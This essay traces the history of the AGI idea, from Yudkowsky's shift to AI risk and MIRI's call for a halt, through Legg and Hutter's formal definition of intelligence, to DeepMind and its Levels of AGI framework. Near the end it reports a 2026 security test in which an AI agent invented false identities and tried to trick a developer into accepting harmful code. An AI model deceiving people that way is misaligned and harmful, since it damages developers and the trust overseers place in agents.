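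Yudkowsky dated the decisive change to late 2002 and traced it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, involving a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind behind it. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky 2008) explains that he had until then contrasted human intelligence with natural selection, which produces well-adapted creatures without foresight. The effect in the story gave him a third example, and he saw that all three were "optimization processes", which push the future into a small part of the possible futures. Such a process need not want anything or know what is right.

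He could now describe a superintelligence without using words like "wisdom". Such a machine needs a model that predicts the outcome of each available action and a function that scores those outcomes. It takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Better predictions help the machine get higher scores, but they do not determine what the function should reward. If programmers replace the function but keep the model, the machine will pursue the new aim just as skilfully. A chess program works this way on a small scale. If someone reverses how it scores positions, the same search will select moves that lead towards a loss.

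When Yudkowsky applied this to his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have converted everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In 1998 he had been able to accept human extinction if it led to something greater, but the design would have achieved nothing of value.

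Bostrom had made much the same point in 1998 with his machine that turned the universe into park benches, so the argument was already available to transhumanists. A single possible design that combines great intelligence with a worthless goal is enough to refute Yudkowsky's old assumption, but it does not show that such a design is likely. In a comment on the essay, Roko objected that many minds, including his own, do not maximise a fixed score, and that nobody has to build one that does. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work that way. To show that the danger was probable, he also had to claim that good goals make up a tiny fraction of the goals a machine might have, so that builders who do not know exactly what they are doing will almost certainly miss them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) he complained that other AGI researchers answered this by asking how he could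 be so sure they would not win the lottery.

Yudkowsky concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. He thought this was hard to say in a field that respected people who had a program, or at least a company that would write one once it had money. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, replied in a comment that this strategy was also risky. He thought making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who solved the safety problem first would probably lose the race. He also expected researchers without a concrete design to study to miss important things. Another commenter answered that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. The companies that later built frontier AI mostly sided with Legg.

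Yudkowsky wrote these confessional essays six years after the event, and admitted in them that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. One commenter remembered the change coming about a year earlier. Yudkowsky's posts and plans from the time are better evidence. They support the general course of his account, but show that he had serious doubts as early as 1998.

The institute changed more slowly than its founder. Until 2006 its stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2007 this became developing a "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. In 2003 it cancelled a programming language it had been developing for AI, but in 2008 it helped to launch OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Yudkowsky meanwhile worked on what a safe machine should aim at, and in 2004 he proposed that it should do what humanity would want if people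 knew more and thought faster. He still hoped that a superior mind could work out what is good, but he now thought it would do so only if someone had designed it to. The institute's change of emphasis was complete by the time *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

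### The Singularity Summits and Peter Thiel

The millionaires Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2000 did appear. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000, and in February 2006 he joined the institute's board of advisors, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology compiled from public records.

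In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with money from Thiel. Kurzweil helped to start the Summit. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism in the Bay Area. Summits followed every year from 2007 to 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose and New York.

Summit speakers included transhumanists such as Kurzweil and established researchers such as Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's work on driverless cars, and Rodney Brooks, who later doubted that AGI would come soon. Speakers did not necessarily share the organisers' beliefs. The Summits mattered mainly because they introduced people who wanted to build AGI to people who could fund it, at a time when few other investors took the subject seriously. DeepMind's founders used the 2010 Summit to approach Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, also became a donor to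 the institute, and that winter he and Edwin Evans matched gifts to it up to $125,000.

### From a new name to a call to halt

In December 2012 Singularity University, a company that taught business people about new technology, acquired the Summit. On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on mathematical research into how a highly intelligent machine might reason and keep its goals. According to the *Timeline*, its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals" if necessary.

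MIRI dropped that last reservation after large language models improved much faster than its theory. In 2023 the institute made policy and public communication its priorities and began to advocate an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The 2002 argument was that programmers would choose a machine's goal and might choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of current systems cannot choose the goal at all. Developers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will pursue once it is much more capable. The book concludes that governments should stop the work by treaty, although in 2000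 Yudkowsky had been ready to help developers evade much milder rules.

The case for a halt is stronger than the case that extinction is certain. If nobody can tell what a superhuman machine will aim at, that is a good reason not to build one yet, but it also makes it hard to be sure that its aims would be fatal.

### Altman's testimony

Yudkowsky was trying to stop Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, from building AGI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

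Altman is a good source on his own interest and on the founding of OpenAI, which he took part in. He had no part in founding DeepMind, but its founders did approach Thiel at the Summit, which supports his account. His claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is an opinion, since nobody knows who would have built what without Yudkowsky. Altman also had a reason to make the claim, because Yudkowsky was publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and the remark implied that Yudkowsky had helped them.

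Even taken at face value, the remark doesn't show which of Yudkowsky's ideas were influential. Someone could learn from him that AGI was possible and important without caring about uploading or endless life. Legg's 2008 comment shows that such influence could be selective, since he took the safety problem seriously but disagreed about what to do first. Other contacts are weaker evidence of influence. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in a 2011 phone call about the institute's work, but this doesn't show that he adopted its views.

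Yudkowsky never gave up his transhumanist hopes. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he had looked forward to endless life and growth for every human being. In December 2002, around the time he decided to stop, he wrote that he would welcome research into enhancing human intelligence and offered his ideas to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on it. In 2008 he still considered death and old age the worst misfortunes that people are dealt. He had wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible because he thought it would protect the future he hoped for from nanotechnology, which he saw as the main threat. The same hopes gave him a reason to stop once he thought that a superintelligence would probably destroy that future.

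## The researchers who gave AGI its name and a formal definition

Yudkowsky and his backers called the machine they wanted to build a "seed AI". The term "artificial general intelligence" already existed when they founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, but its first known use was in a paper about war that few AI researchers had noticed. A group of researchers, some of them transhumanists, came up with the term again around 2002. Five years later two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published an equation that defines intelligence for any machine.

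### A name found twice

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war, for a Foresight Institute conference on nanotechnology. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

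Gubrud was interested in such machines because of what armies might do with them. People had limited the pace of the Cold War, since they got tired, made mistakes and resisted being herded into senseless wars. A fully automated war machine would not have these limits. If its factories could also copy themselves, a country that started one generation of copying late would face a rival with twice as many weapons, so each side would feel pressure to start first. Gubrud cited two forecasters whom transhumanists admired, Moravec on when computers would overtake brains and Vinge on the singularity, but he treated the machine mainly as a danger and concluded that countries would eventually need a single security system.

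Legg later coined the term independently of Gubrud. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about machines with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends to ask for a better title, and Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

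Goertzel was less sure when he told the story again in an interview, *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, from AI Podcast Clips. He thought either Legg or Peter Voss, who ran an AI company in California, had proposed the term in an email discussion. Pei Wang, another former employee, wanted "general artificial intelligence", which is the word order in Chinese. Legg is the more likely source, because Goertzel named only him in the 2011 account, which is closer to the event, and TIME also credits him.

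Goertzel disliked Kurzweil's term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines can really have minds. The alternative, "general intelligence", was familiar to psychologists as what IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still found fault with all three words in "artificial general intelligence". "Artificial" suggests a tool, no real system is completely general, and nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

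Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later, and has joked that he is now waiting for a Russian to turn up with a use of the term from 1953.

Sources disagree about when the book *Artificial General Intelligence* was published. Goertzel gives 2005, while IBM's explanation of the term gives 2007. The later date is probably right, because Hutter, who wrote one of the chapters, cited the book with page numbers and the year 2007. The same list of references dates Voss's chapter to 2005, which suggests that contributors were citing the book before it came out. The abbreviation "AGI" was also in use before then, appearing in an April 2005 discussion of the singularity on the website of IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded.

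### Who was in the group

Goertzel had employed Legg and Wang in the late 1990s at Webmind, his company in New York. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years risked being taken for "a nutcase". The book brought together people who wanted to build them anyway, and a regular conference followed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) counts the 2020 meeting as the thirteenth, which puts the first in 2008 if the group met every year. Goertzel helped to organise the conferences, and the Singularity Institute supported his OpenCog project in 2008.

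Goertzel was a committed transhumanist. In 2007 *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, a periodical of the transhumanist Terasem Movement, published his article on the role of AGI in "cybernetic immortality" next to one on how mind uploading would work. In his book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he looks forward to people merging with technology, uploading their minds and spreading to the stars. He said that he knew Voss from "the transhumanist and singularitarian world".

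He knew others through work or universities. Wang had been a doctoral student of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and had his own approach to AGI. Hutter was a theorist in Switzerland who supervised Legg's doctorate. Neither Wang nor Hutter needed transhumanism to arrive at the subject, though they may not have been indifferent to it. Legg had ties to both academic research and transhumanism. He wrote his master's thesis on Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction, and the Singularity Institute later gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work.

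According to the blog New Savanna, AGI was an aspirational term rather than a technical one, since it did not refer to any particular technology or mechanism. That fairly describes Goertzel's choice. He wanted a title that would attract serious papers on an unfashionable goal, and he picked it before the group had agreed on what the goal was. Legg and Hutter tried to define that goal mathematically.

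### An equation for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then gave each part a mathematical form.

An agent, written π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment, written μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter used rewards because a machine, like a dog, may not understand an explanation of what to do. Chess fits this scheme if the environment rewards a win, and so does almost any other game, puzzle or task.

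The agent's success in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. If one quickly finds a way to get 0.9 every turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1 every turn, the first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual solution is to give later rewards less weight, but any fixed discount rate makes an agent ignore everything beyond some horizon. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments that give at most 1 in total, however long the agent stays. V therefore lies between 0 and 1, and how much speed matters depends on the environment.

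The "wide range" is every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those with an element of chance. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones. They measured the complexity of an environment by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves the weight, which is therefore 2 to the power of minus K. The full measure is

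Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. In words, an agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with the simple environments counting most.

This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. That answer is consistent with the data but would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents, at least on average, for preferring the simpler explanation.

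A toy case with two environments shows how the weights work. The first is a game in which one of two buttons always gives a reward, and the second is chess. Suppose the shortest program for the button game is 2 bits long, giving it a weight of ¼, and the shortest program for chess is 5 bits long, giving it a weight of 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) One agent is a chess specialist that never presses the rewarded button. The other is a simple learner that soon finds that button but plays chess badly.

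| Agent | Reward in button game | Reward in chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | ¼ × 0 + 1/32 × 1 ≈ 0.03 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | ¼ × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.20 |

The learner scores more than six times as high. If both games counted equally, the specialist would win, with an average of 0.5 against 0.45.

Legg and Hutter ranked several real and imaginary agents by the same reasoning. Deep Blue ranks below a program that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation, because the table is somewhat useful in almost every environment. That program fails in a game that rewards it for alternating between two actions, since it keeps no record of its last action. A version with a longer memory succeeds, but it still fails on a playground slide where climbing earns nothing until the next turn. A version that plans two steps ahead can also handle the slide. Each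 program handles more kinds of environment than the one before and has a higher score.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. It gives every computable environment the weight 2 to the power of minus K, and after each observation it revises how likely it is to be in each one. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from this theory, AIXI's top score does not independently confirm that the measure is right. The theory builds on Solomonoff's work on prediction, so the equation comes from the computer science of the Dartmouth generation, although transhumanists were among its first admirers.

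AIXI also cannot be built. Goertzel pointed out that it would need infinite computing power, and he concluded that complete generality is impossible within physics as we know it. AIXI shows that the idea of a fully general agent is mathematically coherent, but whether a physical machine can be as general as a person does not depend on AIXI.

### What is wrong with it

No program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without anyone being able to prove that they will. Legg and Hutter admitted this but said they had written a definition, not a test, and compared it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although nobody can check for every pattern. If they defined it as one that passes a particular set of checks,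 someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already done this for sequence puzzles in the 1990s and tried them on people, with sensible results. One of the easier puzzles was "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. He and David Dowe later designed a test with interactive environments. None of these tests became the standard, and the AGI Society still found no generally accepted test in 2026.

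The second objection is more damaging. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. In the toy case, a machine with the rules of chess built in could reduce chess to 2 bits while the button game takes 5. The specialist then scores 0.25 and the learner 0.05, which reverses their ranking. Changing the machine can alter K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. But each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a difference of only 20 bits can change it by a factor of about a million.

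Legg and Hutter replied that one should use only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and found that it had little effect on how their simple agents ranked. They conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine. This weakens their claim that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", because somebody has to choose the machine.

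Others reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) finds the appeal to Occam's razor unconvincing as a basis for defining intelligence. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no agent does better than any other when all possible problems count equally. But Legg and Hutter's weights may not match anything people care about. An agent could be superb at medicine and engineering and gain almost nothing on their scale, because both fields are complicated and the scale favors simple problems.

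Wang disagreed with Legg and Hutter about whether intelligence requires efficiency. He defined intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", so an agent that needs unlimited computing power would not fit his definition. Legg and Hutter answered that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Similarly, when philosophers imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in a gigantic table, Legg and Hutter said they did not care how it worked if it succeeded in a huge range of environments. The dispute has continued since their paper. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. The 2007 measure partly fits his view because it rewards learning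 from little experience, but it does not account for how much computation the agent uses.

### A scale without people on it

Legg and Hutter's equation made generality a matter of degree, so a slightly more flexible program gets a slightly higher score. A machine could only pass or fail Turing's earlier test, and they complained that this gave researchers little guidance while every machine was far from passing. Their scale also continues past the human level, which suited people who expected machines to keep improving after matching humans.

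But because the measure is a single number, an agent that is mediocre everywhere can get the same score as one that is excellent in some environments and useless in others. Goertzel later proposed defining how general an intelligence is separately from how much of it there is.

Legg and Hutter called their measure "in no way anthropocentric" and did not know where people would rank on it. They suspected that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. This makes the measure an awkward definition of AGI in the ordinary sense, since a machine could outscore every human on it and still be unable to do an office job.

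Later definitions again compared AGI with human abilities. In 2025 a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published a measure that, according to Fortune (2026), covers ten areas of ability drawn from a psychological model of human cognition. In a later statement that the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes, Legg also defines AGI by comparison with people, as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do.

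## DeepMind's pursuit of AGI

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, three years after he and Hutter published their equation for intelligence. The other founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. Of the three, only Legg came from the circle around Goertzel and Yudkowsky.

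### Three founders

Hassabis came to AI through games. He took up chess at four and at 13 was the world's second-highest-rated player under 14. He told Fast Company Middle East that by 16 or 17 it was obvious to him that AI would be his career and, if it could work, "the biggest thing of all time". His fullest biography is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. The book is therefore a good source for how Hassabis sees his own motives, but a less independent check on that view.

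*Book Review*, by the blogger millicosm, retells Mallaby's story of Elixir, the game studio Hassabis founded after university. Its main project was a political simulation with hundreds of characters, each with its own personality. The computers of the time could not run it, the cut-down version disappointed players, and the studio soon folded. Writing rules for artificial characters had convinced Hassabis that such rules would never produce powerful AI, much as Dreyfus had argued in 1965, so he took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how the brain works.

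Hassabis also wanted to use AGI as a scientific instrument. In Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence*, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry that an AGI could simulate the mind, and that researchers could compare the simulation with a real mind. The differences might show what is special about people, perhaps creativity, emotion or dreaming. Transhumanists also wanted to simulate minds, but mostly so that people could live on in the simulation. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses Hassabis's related interest in physics: he wants to know what a classical computer can and cannot model, and what the answer would reveal about reality.

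Legg connected DeepMind to Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky. He had proposed the name AGI and accepted a prize from the Singularity Institute. In millicosm's retelling, Legg talked about radical life extension, while Hassabis dreamed of working out how proteins fold. Suleyman had more immediate concerns; he asked hospital nurses what would help them and learned that they needed better pagers.

In a passage quoted in *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared the assumption that powerful AI would be safest in the hands of a "singleton", a single project with no serious rivals. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build the AI. Mallaby compares this plan to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a child prodigy who saves the world, so Hassabis need not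 have taken it from transhumanists.

### Thiel, Musk and the sale to Google

DeepMind's first funding came through Legg's contacts. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on the *New York Times*, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's home planning to impress him with chess. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both pieces have the same value. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, despite his doubts about its location. According to aibookreview's *Book Review*, Thiel said that investing in AI in Britain was like investing in Cambodia.

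Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because few other people would. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more, because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The transhumanist network had given DeepMind introductions and helped it get started, but the company now needed far more money. Hassabis was spending half his time in California trying to raise it, and he hated doing so.

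DeepMind came to Google's attention when Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, bragged about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company in early 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. The LessWrong reviewer concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

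Hassabis did not fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, so he bargained for conditions. DeepMind kept some independence and its London headquarters, and an ethics and safety board was to oversee how Google used its AI. Suleyman wanted this board more than DeepMind's other leaders did. Hassabis invited Musk to join it to avoid hard feelings, and it met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The investor Reid Hoffman also attended. Musk and Hoffman then backed a rival laboratory, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard at the meeting to betray him.

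The board no longer exists, and millicosm calls the plan a complete failure. Even a stronger board would have had power over only one company. That would have been enough only if DeepMind had remained the only AGI project, as Hassabis imagined.

### Solve intelligence, then everything else

Hassabis has had a two-step plan since DeepMind's founding: "Step one, solve intelligence" and "Step two, solve everything else" (程 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). The reasoning, similar to Good's in the 1960s, is that a machine that can do any intellectual work can also do research on disease, energy and physics, so it makes sense to build the machine first. One early investor called this "finding God's algorithm" (*Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator).

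DeepMind started on the first step with Atari video games. It used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and adjusts itself to favour those that earn a higher score. At the field's largest conference, in December 2013, the team showed its program playing *Breakout*. The project resembled a small-scale test of Legg and Hutter's definition, since it measured how well a learning program collected reward in a range of environments. AlphaGo later mastered the board game Go, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself and far surpassed human players.

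AlphaFold belongs to the second step, but DeepMind built it when the first was still far from complete. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Scientists knew only a few hundred thousand protein structures, too few for conventional machine learning, but they had billions of raw sequences. DeepMind's researchers therefore gave the network each protein together with its evolutionary relatives. Mutations far apart in the sequence may be close together once the protein folds, so comparing relatives gives clues to the shape. The work won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold also weakens the case for solving intelligence first, because it solved a major scientific problem despite being a narrow system.

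Hassabis expects more such successes. He argues that most things in nature, such as the behaviour of a cell or the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that has survived over time, so there should be some pattern that a neural network can learn. But a good prediction still has to pass tests in the real world, and Max More warned in 1998 that even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments. DeepMind spun off Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs with AlphaFold and related systems. Isomorphic has raised about $2.7 billion, but in October 2026 it had not yet begun its first human trial, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

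Millicosm doubts that Hassabis ever believed the singularity was near because, if he had, he would have prioritised automated coding, which can speed up AI research, over quantum chemistry. DeepMind also underestimated how much language models would improve with size, and its scientists disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023, after ChatGPT caught it unprepared. These choices are easy to criticise in hindsight, and Hassabis may have found language models less interesting than science. Still, his priorities differed from those of Good and the young Yudkowsky, who both wanted machines to improve machines before anything else.

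### The Levels of AGI

By 2023 language models could do so many things passably well that some researchers thought they already counted as AGI. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question. Legg was one of its authors. They reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

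1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. It should include both the range of tasks and how well the system performs them.
3. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if nobody has put it to work.
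5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life.
6. The definition should describe stages on the way to AGI, instead of a single endpoint.

The scale combines six levels of performance with two levels of breadth. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
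|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
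| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI best fitted Legg's definition and many others, while OpenAI's definition was closer to Exceptional AGI. People using different definitions can therefore agree about how fast AI is improving and still give very different dates for AGI.

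Morris and colleagues rated a general system by the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, but they neither listed the tasks nor fixed what share counts as "most". They expected the share to be very high, though below 100 per cent. Suppose a model beats 90 per cent of skilled adults on 70 tasks out of 100, and is only slightly better than an unskilled person on the other 30. It is Expert AGI if "most" means 70 per cent of tasks, but only Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if "most" means 90 per cent.

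A separate scale describes how much people let a system do by itself. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers and users can still choose a lower one.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | What would probably make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | Nothing needed |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
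| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does part of the work | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI acts autonomously | A fully independent personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

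The ratings of systems date from September 2023, when the leading language models could write short essays and simple code competently but were at the Emerging level for most tasks, including mathematics. A 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the old ratings, which no longer describe the best systems. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That performance is far above the median skilled adult's in a subject where the 2023 models ranked with unskilled people. Astra's overall level depends on which tasks count and how many it must pass.

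The autonomy scale is also dated. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents (Level 5) to arrive with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and assumed that they would act as people wanted without constant supervision. Axios describes a 2026 security test in which one of Anthropic's agents invented false identities and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting harmful code. The agent had much of the independence of Level 5 but did not behave as the scale assumed it would.

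Other researchers have criticised the framework itself. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed several levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they did so because they objected to a scale on which a system is either narrow or general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a laboratory wrote the framework and that no fixed procedure governs changes to its levels or benchmarks. Google DeepMind could therefore help to decide when its own product qualifies as AGI.

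DeepMind began to address the lack of tests for AGI in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divided intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposed giving AI systems and people the same unpublished tasks, having outside auditors check the results, and calculating the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. Scoring the faculties separately would reveal serious weaknesses that a high average could hide. The paper found that good tests were still lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

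The new proposal also changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Under the 2023 framework, a system that writes code is compared with people who can program. Most people in the new sample probably cannot program, so a system could beat the median much more easily.

### A forecast that keeps getting shorter

For a long time Hassabis said AGI was at least five to ten years away. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years, with computing power the biggest bottleneck, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would take two to three years, adding, "It's soon" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The latest date in his estimate moved from about 2031 to 2029 in four months.

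Legg's forecast has been much steadier. In a blog post at the end of 2011 he kept to an earlier estimate centred on 2028, and in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, which concerned systems at the Exceptional level, Rohin Shah and colleagues were highly uncertain about timing. They thought it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030, and wanted safety measures that could be ready quickly.

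澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs as one basis for Hassabis's latest date for AGI. That is weak evidence, because better drug-design software does not show that a machine is becoming general. Astra's results in mathematics are a better reason to shorten a forecast. As the head of an AI company, Hassabis also gains from making its goal look close, though this does not explain why he gave longer estimates for so many years.

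At an event in June 2026, Hassabis said that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He repeated the phrase in a July essay. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and expected it in "a few short years". He thought its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and come ten times as fast, bringing new drugs, clean energy and perhaps an end to scarcity.

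Hassabis used the transhumanists' word "singularity" to mean the dawn of a new age, a less specific idea than Vinge's breakdown of prediction or Good's intelligence explosion. He asked how "the human condition itself" might change, but he offered no programme of life extension or uploading and wanted society as a whole to decide.

Much of the essay is about oversight. Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most capable models. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of selling them in America. The body might even coordinate a slowdown. This plan goes much further than the 2014 ethics board because it would apply to every leading laboratory. But in October he said that bad regulation was worse than none, and that laws written before people understood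 the technology would almost certainly be bad. These positions are compatible if technical experts write the rules and keep changing them, but his plan would still need legal force once passing the tests became compulsory.

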